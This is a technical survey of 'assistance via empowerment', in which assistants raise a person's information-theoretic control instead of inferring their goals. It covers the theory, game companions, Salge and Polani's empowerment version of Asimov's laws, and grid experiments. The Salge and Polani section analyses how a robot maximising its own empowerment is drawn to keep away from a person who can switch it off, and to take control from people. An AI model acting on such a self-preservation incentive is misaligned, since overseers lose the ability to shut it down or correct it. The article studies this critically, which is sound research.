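# Assistance via empowerment: helping people by widening what they can do, without inferring their goals

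## The problem of unknown goals, and what empowerment measures

Assistance via empowerment is an approach to building artificial assistants that help a person without first working out what the person wants. The assistant chooses its actions to raise the person's empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much the person's own actions can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) named the approach in *AvE*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) had already proposed the quantity, in *Empowerment*, as something an animal or a robot might seek for itself when it has no more specific goal. The assistant can be a robot, a character in a computer game or a program that completes code, and much of the testing has used simulated people.

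### How assistants usually help

In most research on assistance, the assistant watches the person, estimates the goal behind the behaviour, and helps with that goal. This is called goal inference, and its standard tool is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores states and actions, and searches for a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it.

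People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume they are noisily rational, meaning that they take better actions more often but don't always take the best one. The probability of action a in state s under goal θ is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)), where Q is the value of the action for that goal and β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. The assistant can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the candidate goals after each action it sees.

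Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in using standard inverse reinforcement learning for assistance. The first is that the robot may adopt its owner's reward as its own. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should not try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by making the robot's objective to maximize the owner's reward, which it has to learn. The harder flaw is that the method treats the person as an expert acting alone, when a person who has a helper should behave differently. They therefore defined what is now called an assistance game, a formal model in which person and assistant both act and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

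In their office-supplies example, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the assistant can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. An assistant that treats this as expert behaviour infers only that the paperclip weight is above 0.5. It averages over the possible weights (0.75, if all weights were equally likely beforehand) and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the person, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. People in an assistance game therefore have a reason to teach the assistant what they value. Here, the person does better by making one of each, even though that pair is worth slightly less than two paperclips, because of what the assistant will infer from it.

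For years, nobody could solve assistance games of realistic size, because the assistant has to plan while uncertain about the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game, in which it helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world. The game has over 10^400 possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. The assistant combines a tree search with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. With its help, the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break fell from about 200 to 158, and the finished share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. Goal inference can therefore work even with a huge number of possible goals, at least where the goals have as much structure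 as houses do. But it still required an accurate model of how people build, which is the first reason to consider an alternative.

### Where the inference goes wrong

One standard way for goal inference to fail is for the assistant to have a wrong model of how people act. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a simple example in which a person on a grid looks only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward and never notice a better one further off. An assistant that assumes the person is noisily rational wrongly concludes that the far reward can't be worth much more than the near one. In the paper's experiments, inference was much worse when the assistant wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it knew the person's type of irrationality.

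How far a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward depends on the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. But the proof places the person's biases at exactly the actions in the data, which is not how people are biased. They also proved that the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition means that making a goal more important never brings back an action that it had already made less attractive. Their simulations and their data from real people fit this second result better. Reward inference can therefore probably tolerate a slightly wrong model, but not necessarily a very wrong one, such as a model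 that assumes a person plans thirty steps ahead when they plan only three.

The other standard failure is a list of candidate goals that omits the true one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about does not include distance to the table, but it still updates on the push, shifting probability toward whichever listed goal fits least badly. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help, because all the uncertainty is about which item on the list is right. Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate β as well. If every goal on the list makes the push look close to random, the robot should conclude that it does not understand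 the push and learn little from it. They acknowledge that this works less well as the list gets richer, since a long list will usually contain some wrong goal that explains the push reasonably well.

Even if the robot's list of possible goals is complete, the person may be unable to get the one they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The L shape needs one more on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs the next block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wants the L would choose the side half the time, and that someone who wants the other shape would always choose it. If the robot initially gives the other shape probability b, a block at the side raises that to 2b/(1 + b), however rational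 the robot takes the person to be. For b = 0.3 the result is 0.46, so the robot still considers the L more likely and puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. Both moves end in an L, and a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L will build it whatever the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy still relies on inferring the goal. In the class of games they study, a robot that reads the person's move as a deliberate signal can identify the goal in one step.

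Sometimes there is also no stable goal to infer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that people may not know what they want or may change their minds.

### Leaving the goal to the person

Du and colleagues propose that the assistant increase the person's control over their surroundings and leave the choice of goal to them. Suppose someone wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects aside and let the person walk. Moving the objects doesn't require guessing which room the person is heading for, and it lets them act for themselves. The assistant must still know what the person can do and what would follow from it, though this is less than knowing their goal. The extra control is also not guaranteed to be over anything the person cares about.

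### Empowerment in bits

"Control" is too vague to optimise without a precise definition. Information theory provides one by treating the world as a communication channel, with the person's actions as the input and the later state of the world as the output. An action made a difference if an onlooker could tell from the later state which action the person took.

The building block is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x), which measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit; three equally likely places have log2 3, about 1.58. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

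I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

that is, the uncertainty about the later state S, minus whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the action A. This number depends on the person's habits. Someone who always does the same thing transmits no information, however many other things they could have done. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all possible ways of choosing the actions. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of this particular channel. In the notation Du and colleagues use, give or take a symbol:

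E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state after the last of them, and p(a) is a probability distribution over sequences. When every sequence has one certain outcome, no uncertainty remains once the sequence is fixed, so the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. This value doesn't increase when the person gains an action that changes nothing or a second way of getting the same result.

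Someone has to choose which outcomes count as different. In the 2005 paper, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are different outcomes only if the agent can feel its hands as well as sense the page. Du and colleagues end the channel at the state of the world instead, so the assistant's designer decides which features that state includes.

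The number T is the horizon, and the scores depend heavily on it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate this with a maze of 10 by 10 cells in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. At a horizon of one step there are at most five outcomes, and a cell in the middle of a tiny room scores the same as one in an open field. At five steps the scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46), and the well-connected parts of the maze score highest. At a hundred steps the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, so every cell scores log2 100, about 6.64 bits. An assistant using that horizon would have no reason to do anything, because no cell would score higher than any other.

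In this calculation, the action sequences are open-loop, meaning the person fixes all T actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. Real people adjust as they go, and a closed-loop version allows for this by letting each action depend on what has happened so far. Empowerment in this version is at least as high, because a person who can observe the results can also ignore them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the closed-loop form for this reason. Most earlier work used the open-loop form because each sequence can be treated as a single action, which makes it much easier to handle.

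The maximisation over p(a) is easy to misread. It looks like a claim that the person acts so as to spread out over as many outcomes as possible, or an instruction that they should. It is neither. Du and colleagues call the distribution a probing distribution, and it "never generates the behavior directly". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximiser as a device for scoring a state. A telephone line has the same capacity whether anyone is talking or not, and in the same way a person's empowerment in a given state is the same whether they mean to use all their options, one of them, or none. (*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* departs from this and uses effective empowerment, the same mutual information computed for the way the person actually behaves.)

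### Four doors

Du and colleagues introduce their method with a drawing of a person in a room where a robot operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals wrongly guesses B and opens only that door, while a robot that uses empowerment opens both B and C. The drawing has no numbers, but they are easy to add if we take a horizon just long enough to walk through one door and count only which room the person ends up in.

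| Open doors | Places the person can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| none | the room | log2 1 = 0 bits |
| C | the room, behind C | log2 2 = 1 bit |
| C and D | the room, behind C | 1 bit |
| B and C | the room, behind B, behind C | log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| all four | the room, behind B, behind C | 1.58 bits |

D leads to the same place as C, so opening it as well adds nothing. Opening A adds nothing either, because it is too small for the person to pass. The robot therefore still needs to know something about the person, since it would get this calculation wrong if it had the wrong idea of their size. The same measure applies to the block-building case, where the person has two moves but both end in an L, so their influence over the finished shape is 0 bits.

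The example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the robot can open as many doors as it likes. If it could open only one, B and C would score 1 bit each, and empowerment would give no reason to prefer the door the person wants. Even a weak hint about the goal, such as a step towards C, would help, but a robot that maximises empowerment ignores it. The measure also doesn't depend on what is behind the doors, so a broom cupboard counts for as much as the way out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, even when one arrangement would let the person reach every goal they might have, an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer another that gives them broad influence over things irrelevant to all of those goals.

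Counting places works only while actions do what they should. Now give the person a switch with two positions, which send a lift up or down, and let the wiring swap the two 10% of the time. If the person uses both positions equally often, the lift is equally likely to end up at the top or the bottom, so H(S) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the position of the switch is still unsure about the lift, and that leftover uncertainty is

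H(S | A) = −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

which leaves 0.53 bits of empowerment where a reliable switch would give 1. No other way of using the switch does better. With one position 90% of the time, for instance, the mutual information is only about 0.21 bits. Two outcomes are still reachable, but a tenth of the errors one could make have cost nearly half the control.

If the wiring swaps the positions half the time, empowerment is zero, as it should be. If it swaps them every time, empowerment is back at a full bit, because a person who knows that the switch does the opposite of its label can still choose whether to go up or down. A person who doesn't know this will go down whenever they want to go up. Empowerment measures the influence available to a person who knows how things work, so an assistant that raises it may not have helped a person who doesn't.

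### Computing it

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is a standard method for small, noisy problems such as the switch. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then calculates how far each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome, shifts probability toward the sequences with the most distinctive results, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

The algorithm's table can become too large to compute with, because it needs a row for every action sequence and a column for every possible final state. With the maze's five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly ten million of ten, and about 95 trillion of twenty. An assistant also needs the capacity for every state it might bring about, not just the current one. In continuous settings, where positions and speeds take any value, the sums become integrals that are hard to evaluate, and the capacity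 can be infinite if the model has no noise.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. Some estimate a lower bound on empowerment with neural networks. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the channel near the current trajectory as linear, adds sensor noise to keep the capacity finite, and applies a textbook solution for such channels. Du and colleagues judged the methods available in 2020 too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it, so they replaced empowerment with the spread of the states in which random action sequences end. This proxy is faster to compute and should rise and fall with empowerment, but they acknowledge that it assumes noise is weak and about the same everywhere. The lift shows why that assumption matters. Random use of the switch leaves the lift at the top half the time and at the bottom the other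 half, whether the wiring swaps the positions in a tenth of cases or in half of them. The spread is the same, but the empowerment is 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

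## Game companions and a replacement for Asimov's laws, 2016–2017

Researchers first used empowerment to build artificial agents that raised their own. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues proposed in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* that an agent could also support a partner by raising the partner's empowerment, or challenge them by lowering it. They were interested in machines that make art or music with people, and offered predictions but no experiment.

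The same year, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, tried the idea in a computer game. An NPC (non-player character) is a character the computer controls. Most companion NPCs follow hand-written rules, which tend to fail when the game changes in ways their programmers didn't foresee. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would behave sensibly even in a game whose levels or rules a program had generated. They gave it three duties: to keep the player able to play, to support the player without getting in the way, and to keep itself in working order so it can keep helping.

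### Three terms in one objective

The companion picks the action with the highest expected value of a weighted sum:

0.5 · E(player) + 0.3 · E(transfer) + 0.2 · E(companion)

E(player) is the player's empowerment, measured from the player's actions to the player's later sensor readings, and E(companion) is the same quantity for the companion. E(transfer) is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, so it measures how much the companion could affect what the player perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues call the scheme coupled empowerment maximisation.

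The transfer term is meant to keep the companion where it can help, a condition called operational proximity. This doesn't have to mean staying close, since a companion that can operate terminals but can't fight might help most from a distance, by unlocking doors.

To score an action, the companion simulates it, then the enemies' replies, then every move the player might make next. It calculates the three quantities and averages each one across the resulting states, treating all the player's moves as equally likely. The horizon is two actions. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment and acknowledge that these weights might not suit another game.

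They also claim that the scheme brings the player's goals into the companion's policy. This is too strong, because nothing in the sum depends on what the player is trying to do. The claim also requires that progress towards the goal give the player more options and influence, an assumption that appears in *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), a follow-up that lowers the player's empowerment to produce enemies. The assumption holds for collecting weapons or building units, but it would fail in a game where the player has to use up their last resources to win.

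### What the companion did without a script

The test game was a small dungeon crawler in which the player moves through rooms and corridors towards a goal while enemies chase or shoot at whoever is closest. Guckelsberger and colleagues set up a few situations and watched what the companion did.

In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. Because a dead player has zero empowerment, the companion kills the enemy, even if that enemy is no danger to the companion. It does this whenever the weight on the player's empowerment is above zero, whatever the other two weights are.

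However, the companion protected only players who were already close to death. In many games, a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so an injury doesn't reduce empowerment until it kills. A companion that looks two actions ahead can't foresee a death that is three hits away. Guckelsberger and colleagues added noise to the transition probabilities, which made a character's actions more likely to have no more effect than idling when its health was lower. For example, a player who can either step forward or stay put has 1 bit of empowerment at full health. If a step works only half the time at half health, and otherwise leaves the player in place, empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits. With this correction, the companion also protected the player from injury.

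The companion needs the transfer term to follow the player into corridors. If we count only positions and ignore diagonal moves, a character in the middle of an open room can reach 13 cells within two steps, which is 3.70 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, it can reach only 5, or 2.32 bits. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore stay in the middle of the room while the player walked away. Guckelsberger and colleagues found that the companion followed the player through when the transfer weight was 0.3 or more. The default weight is at the bottom of that range.

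Near the player, the companion also has to avoid blocking them. Standing directly beside the player removes some of the player's moves, which lowers E(player), while moving far away lowers E(transfer). The companion settled on the cells diagonal to the player and either went ahead or followed.

But the companion also tended to flee from the player, because it treated all the player's moves as equally likely, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues added an assumption they call trust, which excludes from the calculation any player action that is likely enough to cut the companion's empowerment to zero. They regard the health correction as a convenience for short horizons, but consider this kind of coordination strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. So although the companion didn't have to infer the player's goal, it still needed an assumption about how the player would behave.

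In the hardest case, enemies threatened both characters at once. When the player could survive a hit, the companion escaped its own attacker first, let the player take the damage, then killed the player's attacker and finally its own. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. The health correction works against the player here, because a player so badly wounded has little empowerment left to lose, but a weight of 0.5 was enough to overcome this.

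These behaviours are impressive for a formula with three weights, but the evidence comes from hand-built situations that the designers observed while they were still adjusting the formula. They left testing whether people would enjoy playing with the companion to future work. A later master's thesis at Aalto University, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the scheme on a larger scale, with 39,240 runs on 120 maps and a planning algorithm controlling the player. The setting meant to produce an enemy lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. The thesis used only one test game, and a simulated player that plans well may need less help than a person. Still, it is the only one of these tests that counted points, and it does not support the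 claim that raising E(player) generally helps the player win.

### A quantity for each law

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied a similar set of quantities to robots. The first of the laws, which come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless this conflicts with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. A robot can't follow these laws without first understanding words like "harm", whose meaning people dispute in court. Salge and Polani propose that the robot instead raise three measurable quantities.

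| Law | Quantity | Channel | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: no harm to people | human empowerment | person's actions to person's sensors | the robot protects the person and keeps out of their way |
| Second: obedience | human-to-robot transfer empowerment | person's actions to robot's sensors | the robot stays within the person's influence and reacts predictably |
| Third: self-protection | robot empowerment | robot's actions to robot's sensors | the robot avoids damage and breakdown |

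The simulation for the First Law has a person whose way is blocked by a laser that can't hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot is right beside the person and restricts their movement. If the robot is far away, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so this term gives the robot no reason to come closer.

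The Third Law's term, the robot's own empowerment, can drive the robot away from people. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance and lower than usual just outside it, because the person might step towards the robot. Predicting the person's movements better makes the dangerous area smaller and more sharply defined. Without better predictions, a robot that maximises its own empowerment tends to avoid people because they are unpredictable.

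The transfer term counteracts this. In the same simulation, it produces a ring of higher values around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or keep it running by stepping away. In a variant where the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, the values are high wherever the robot has a clear view and is not too close.

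### Why they reversed the direction of influence

The dungeon companion raised its own influence on the player, while Salge and Polani's robot raises the person's influence on the robot. Salge and Polani acknowledge that either version makes the robot follow the person, but they prefer theirs partly because the robot has to adapt rather than the person. When the person moves, the robot can see this and respond, and its response changes what it senses next. The robot can therefore strengthen the person's influence by responding more consistently. The robot's influence on the person depends instead on how the person responds, so strengthening it this way would require the person to become more predictable to the robot. The robot can't optimise the person's responses, and Salge and Polani don't think people should have to change them for the robot.

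They also point out that control over a shared variable is limited. The robot starts to lose control of its position in exactly the ring where the person gains influence over it. A robot that sought influence over the person would therefore have an incentive to take control away from them. The dungeon companion's influence on the player, for example, included the ability to block or shoot them.

Even in the reversed direction, the term does not measure obedience. A robot that always went left when the person waved it right would score as well as one that went right, just as the lift with the reversed switch still scored a full bit. Salge and Polani hope that people would learn how the robot reacts and use their own movements as simple commands, but they accept that this is far from following spoken orders.

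### When the terms conflict

Asimov's laws have a strict order, and Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest ranking the three quantities in a similar way for games, with the player's empowerment first, then transfer, then the companion's own empowerment. Salge and Polani object that two actions nearly always differ at least slightly in human empowerment. Under a strict ranking, this difference would decide the choice, and the other two quantities would have no effect.

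They also doubt that people want the laws' strict order. Suppose a robot must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Under the laws it must avoid the scratch, although people would then lose all the help and protection that robots could have given. The dungeon companion made a more reasonable trade when it let the player take a hit to keep itself alive.

A weighted sum allows such trades, but someone must choose the weights. Salge and Polani don't propose any for their robot, and each of their own simulations maps a single quantity rather than combining the three terms. The combined behaviour they show comes from the dungeon game, where the transfer term measured the companion's influence on the player rather than the person's influence on the robot. This leaves an important conflict in the shutdown simulation unresolved. The robot's own empowerment is a reason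 to keep away from the person who can switch it off, while the transfer term is a reason to stay where that person can choose whether to do so. What the robot did would depend on the weights.

They suggest avoiding the choice by using human empowerment alone, with a long enough horizon. A robot that looked far ahead would keep itself working because a broken robot can't protect anyone, and it would remain responsive because this extends what the person can do. The other two terms would then be short-term substitutes for long-term human empowerment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue similarly that an AI system would have reason to protect itself if its objective were built only on people's ability to attain many possible goals. They use a different measure, so their argument doesn't settle whether the same is true of empowerment.

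Salge and Polani present their version as a conjecture. It is plausible for irreversible losses, such as the destruction of all robots, which would lower human empowerment even at a long horizon. It is less convincing for losses a person could eventually recover from, because these can disappear at a long horizon, as the differences between cells did in the maze. Empowerment is also hardest to compute at long horizons.

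### What the scheme cannot guarantee

Salge and Polani intend the three quantities to be secondary to the robot's task, and don't claim that they are a complete account of ethical behaviour. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it couldn't recognise the value of a restriction whose benefits come only later, such as an environmental law.

The robot must also recognise the person and have a model of what they can do and sense. The sensors that the model gives the person determine which abilities the robot will protect. In the laser simulation, the person's sensors register only the person's position, so an injury that hurt without limiting movement would not count as a loss. If the model let both the person and the robot sense everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be equal, and the robot could no longer prioritise the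 first over the second.

If the robot learns its model as it goes, gaps in the model look like noise in the world and lower the empowerment it calculates. Such a robot may at first avoid unfamiliar people and situations, and Salge and Polani suggest that it would need something like the socialisation of a young animal. They also point out that the transfer term is supposed to reward a robot for reacting to the person, but the usual open-loop calculation doesn't account for reactions, so they conclude that it needs a closed-loop version.

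Neither paper measured whether the scheme helps real people. Salge and Polani describe an earlier experiment in which a physical robot followed a person around obstacles, but its programmers had hard-coded it to follow, and it used only its own empowerment, not the person's, to avoid tight spaces. Du and colleagues describe both papers as conceptual discussions. They say their own study, four years after the dungeon game, was to their knowledge the first to use the idea successfully with real users.

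## Moving blocks for a trapped person: empowerment against goal inference

Du and colleagues ran two experiments. In the simpler one, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a small grid, and an assistant has to clear the way. They compared an assistant that raises the person's empowerment with one that tries to work out where the person is going.

### The assistant's reward

Du and colleagues add one term to an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward:

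R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h the person's. R_original covers whatever matters regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in their current state. The nonnegative coefficient c_emp sets how much each bit of that empowerment counts relative to the rest of the reward. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

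The dungeon companion's objective had three empowerment terms, and this one keeps only the person's. It includes neither the person's goal nor their policy. The assistant treats the person's actions as part of how the world changes from one step to the next. To estimate E_human on the grid, it assumes that the person can step into any adjacent free cell.

One conference reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper found it unclear what role reinforcement learning played on the grid, where the assistant can calculate empowerment directly. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of the E_human term and provides little evidence about how to balance that term against another task.

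### Boxed in

The simulated person walks greedily towards a goal cell and can't move the blocks. The assistant can move a block to any open adjacent cell. It sees the blocks and the person but not the goal. To estimate empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks.

Du and colleagues tried various starting positions and reported two in detail. In one, the person stands at the centre of the grid with a block on each of the four sides. In the other, the person stands in a corner, where two blocks are enough to trap them. An unobstructed person has the most empowerment at the centre and the least in a corner. The team ran 100 trials with random goals in each condition and counted a trial as a failure if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

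A boxed-in person can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is log2 1 = 0 bits. Suppose the assistant pushes the right-hand block one cell further right. Within two steps, the person can now stay put, step into the gap, or continue up or down from there. That makes four reachable cells, or log2 4 = 2 bits. If the person is at the centre of an otherwise empty grid, pushing any of the other three blocks outwards would also give 2 bits. The assistant therefore has no reason to start on the side that faces the goal, and the person may have to wait for another block to move or take a detour.

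### Reliable but slower

Du and colleagues gave the goal-inference assistant a list of candidate goals, either two cells or every cell on the grid, and had it update each goal's probability after each of the person's actions. For comparison, they ran an assistant that knew the goal.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |
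| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |

Goal inference with a short and correct list is clearly better than empowerment. It never fails, and at the centre it gets the person to the goal in little more than half the time empowerment takes. When the list is wrong or very long, goal inference fails in about half the trials at the centre and about a tenth in the corner. With 100 trials per condition, the differences between a wrong list and a long one are too small to mean much.

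The step counts leave out failed trials. At the centre, goal inference with every cell as a candidate averages 2.27 steps, the lowest of any method except the one that knows the goal, but that average covers only the half of its trials that succeeded. Counting each failure as the full 1,000 steps raises the average to about 501.

How much this matters depends on how many steps a failure counts as. For the person at the centre whose goal is missing from a list of two, counting each failure as only seven steps would give an average of 4.97, already slightly worse than empowerment's 4.80. If each failure counts as the full 1,000 steps, omitting the true goal from the list once in 200 times would cancel goal inference's advantage. With Du and colleagues' faster proxy in place of empowerment, the person took 6.71 steps at the centre and 8.79 in the corner, where one trial failed.

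However, the grid suits empowerment. Another reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper objected that in both experiments, having more reachable states directly makes the person more likely to reach the goal. A goal at the end of a narrow tunnel would be a harder test. Within two steps, someone at the dead end of a tunnel can reach only 3 cells (1.58 bits), compared with 13 in an open room, so an assistant that adds up the person's empowerment over many steps might do best by blocking the tunnel's entrance before the person goes in. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later used more complex versions of the grid.

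### A block on top of the goal

The failures happen because the assistant is mistaken or unsure about the goal and moves a block onto it. The person walks up to the block and waits in the next cell. Du and colleagues explain that the person can't give the assistant any more information about the goal. The assistant's probabilities for the possible goals don't change, so it leaves the block there until the trial runs out.

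An assistant that maximises empowerment gets out of this situation because, as Du and colleagues put it on the project's website, blocking the person would reduce their empowerment. The assistant may still cover the goal, since doing so reduces the person's empowerment no more than covering any similarly placed cell. But a person who wants to reach a covered cell will stand next to it, and a block reduces their empowerment more when it is next to them. In open space, a block there leaves 11 cells they can reach within two steps, or 3.46 bits of empowerment. Pushing the block one cell away raises this to 12 cells, or 3.58 bits, and uncovers the goal, even though the assistant never learned that the goal was there.

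### Would better inference escape?

Goal inference can avoid the loop. Standing still next to a block is evidence about what a person wants, since someone heading for an open cell would normally keep walking.

Suppose the assistant assigns 90% probability to the person's goal being a particular open cell and 10% to it being the cell under the block. It expects a person whose goal is the open cell to stand still by mistake in one step out of ten, and a person whose goal is the covered cell to stand still in nine out of ten. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the open cell. If the person stands still for one step, the odds become even, and after a second they are 9 to 1 in favour of the covered cell. The assistant would then move the block.

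The assistant in the experiment evidently did not learn this from waiting. It may have ignored steps in which the person stayed put, or treated waiting as equally likely under every goal. Another reviewer asked how it updated its probabilities, and the main text describes this only in general terms. Its handling of waiting matters most in the condition where every cell was a candidate, because the true goal was on the list and an assistant with a reasonable model of waiting could probably have avoided most of the failures. The 50% success rate is therefore stronger evidence against that particular assistant than against goal inference with many candidates.

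If the true goal is missing from the list, better updating isn't enough. Waiting is about equally unlikely under both wrong candidates, so their relative probabilities barely change. The assistant has to notice that neither candidate explains what the person is doing. Bobu and colleagues' robot, which estimates how well its goals fit the behaviour, could notice the poor fit and learn little from the behaviour. That would be sensible for a robot about to make a mistake, but a trapped person needs the assistant to act.

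An assistant should also do better if it accounts for its uncertainty about the goal when choosing actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that minimises the expected cost over all the goals and plans it still considers possible, rather than acting on the most likely one. If a cell has a 2% chance of being the goal and covering the goal adds 1,000 steps, covering that cell has an expected cost of 20 steps, far more than successful trials took on average.

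But the assistant has to calculate correctly how much covering the goal would set the person back. The 2024 method uses an approximation called QMDP, which evaluates an action as if all uncertainty about the goal would disappear after the next step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this as generally optimistic. On the grid, it would lead the assistant to underestimate the harm of covering the goal, because the assistant would expect to learn of its mistake immediately and move the block off again. The assistant would also have to be right about how it learns from the person's behaviour, or it would end up in the same loop.

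A rule against covering possible goals does not work either. Each block covers one cell, so if every cell is a candidate, the assistant can't move any block without covering a candidate. If the list of candidates has only two cells and omits the true goal, the assistant can still cover the true goal. Making the assistant undo its last move whenever the person stopped would work better, but that is close to what the empowerment assistant already does.

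### Using both

Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid of goal inference and empowerment. They say that switching to empowerment would easily resolve the failures of goal inference, because the assistant would move the block away from the waiting person. They leave the design of the hybrid to future work.

The reverse order also makes sense. A boxed-in person can't walk towards anything, so the assistant has little to infer their goal from unless it can see which way they try to go. It could first open the box to increase the person's options, then watch where they head. Either way, the assistant needs some test for when to switch.

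In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built an assistant that moves gradually between general and specific help. In their simulated homes, a person does chores such as setting a table or filling a dishwasher, and the assistant has to work out which objects they need, how many, and where to put them. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each. If the person does something that a predicted plan does not contain, the assistant discards that goal. When none are left, it asks the network for 20 more. This lets it recover when its list is wrong, but it still depends on the network being able to propose the right goal.

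To choose what to do, the assistant scores each possible intermediate result by multiplying the chance that the person needs it by the time it would save them, then subtracting its own effort and any extra disturbance to the home. Suppose 18 of the 20 goals call for another plate but split evenly between two tables. Handing the person a plate then has a 0.9 probability of being useful, compared with 0.45 for putting it on either table. The assistant tends to hand objects over when it is unsure where they should go. It also puts back things that turn out not to be needed, a kind of repair the goal-inference assistant on the grid never made.

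Puig and colleagues compared this method with several others, including one they called empowerment, and found that theirs sped the person up most. Because the empowerment method gave only a low speedup, they concluded that effective help requires inferring goals as the person acts. But their empowerment method differed considerably from Du and colleagues'. At each step, it drew 20 goals at random, planned for all of them, and helped with the most common intermediate result. It did not count the states the person could reach. The comparison shows that help useful for an average chore is a poor substitute for knowing which chore the person is doing, but it is only weak evidence about empowerment as a measure of control. Their experiment with ten real participants did not include the empowerment method.

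### How far assistance games have come

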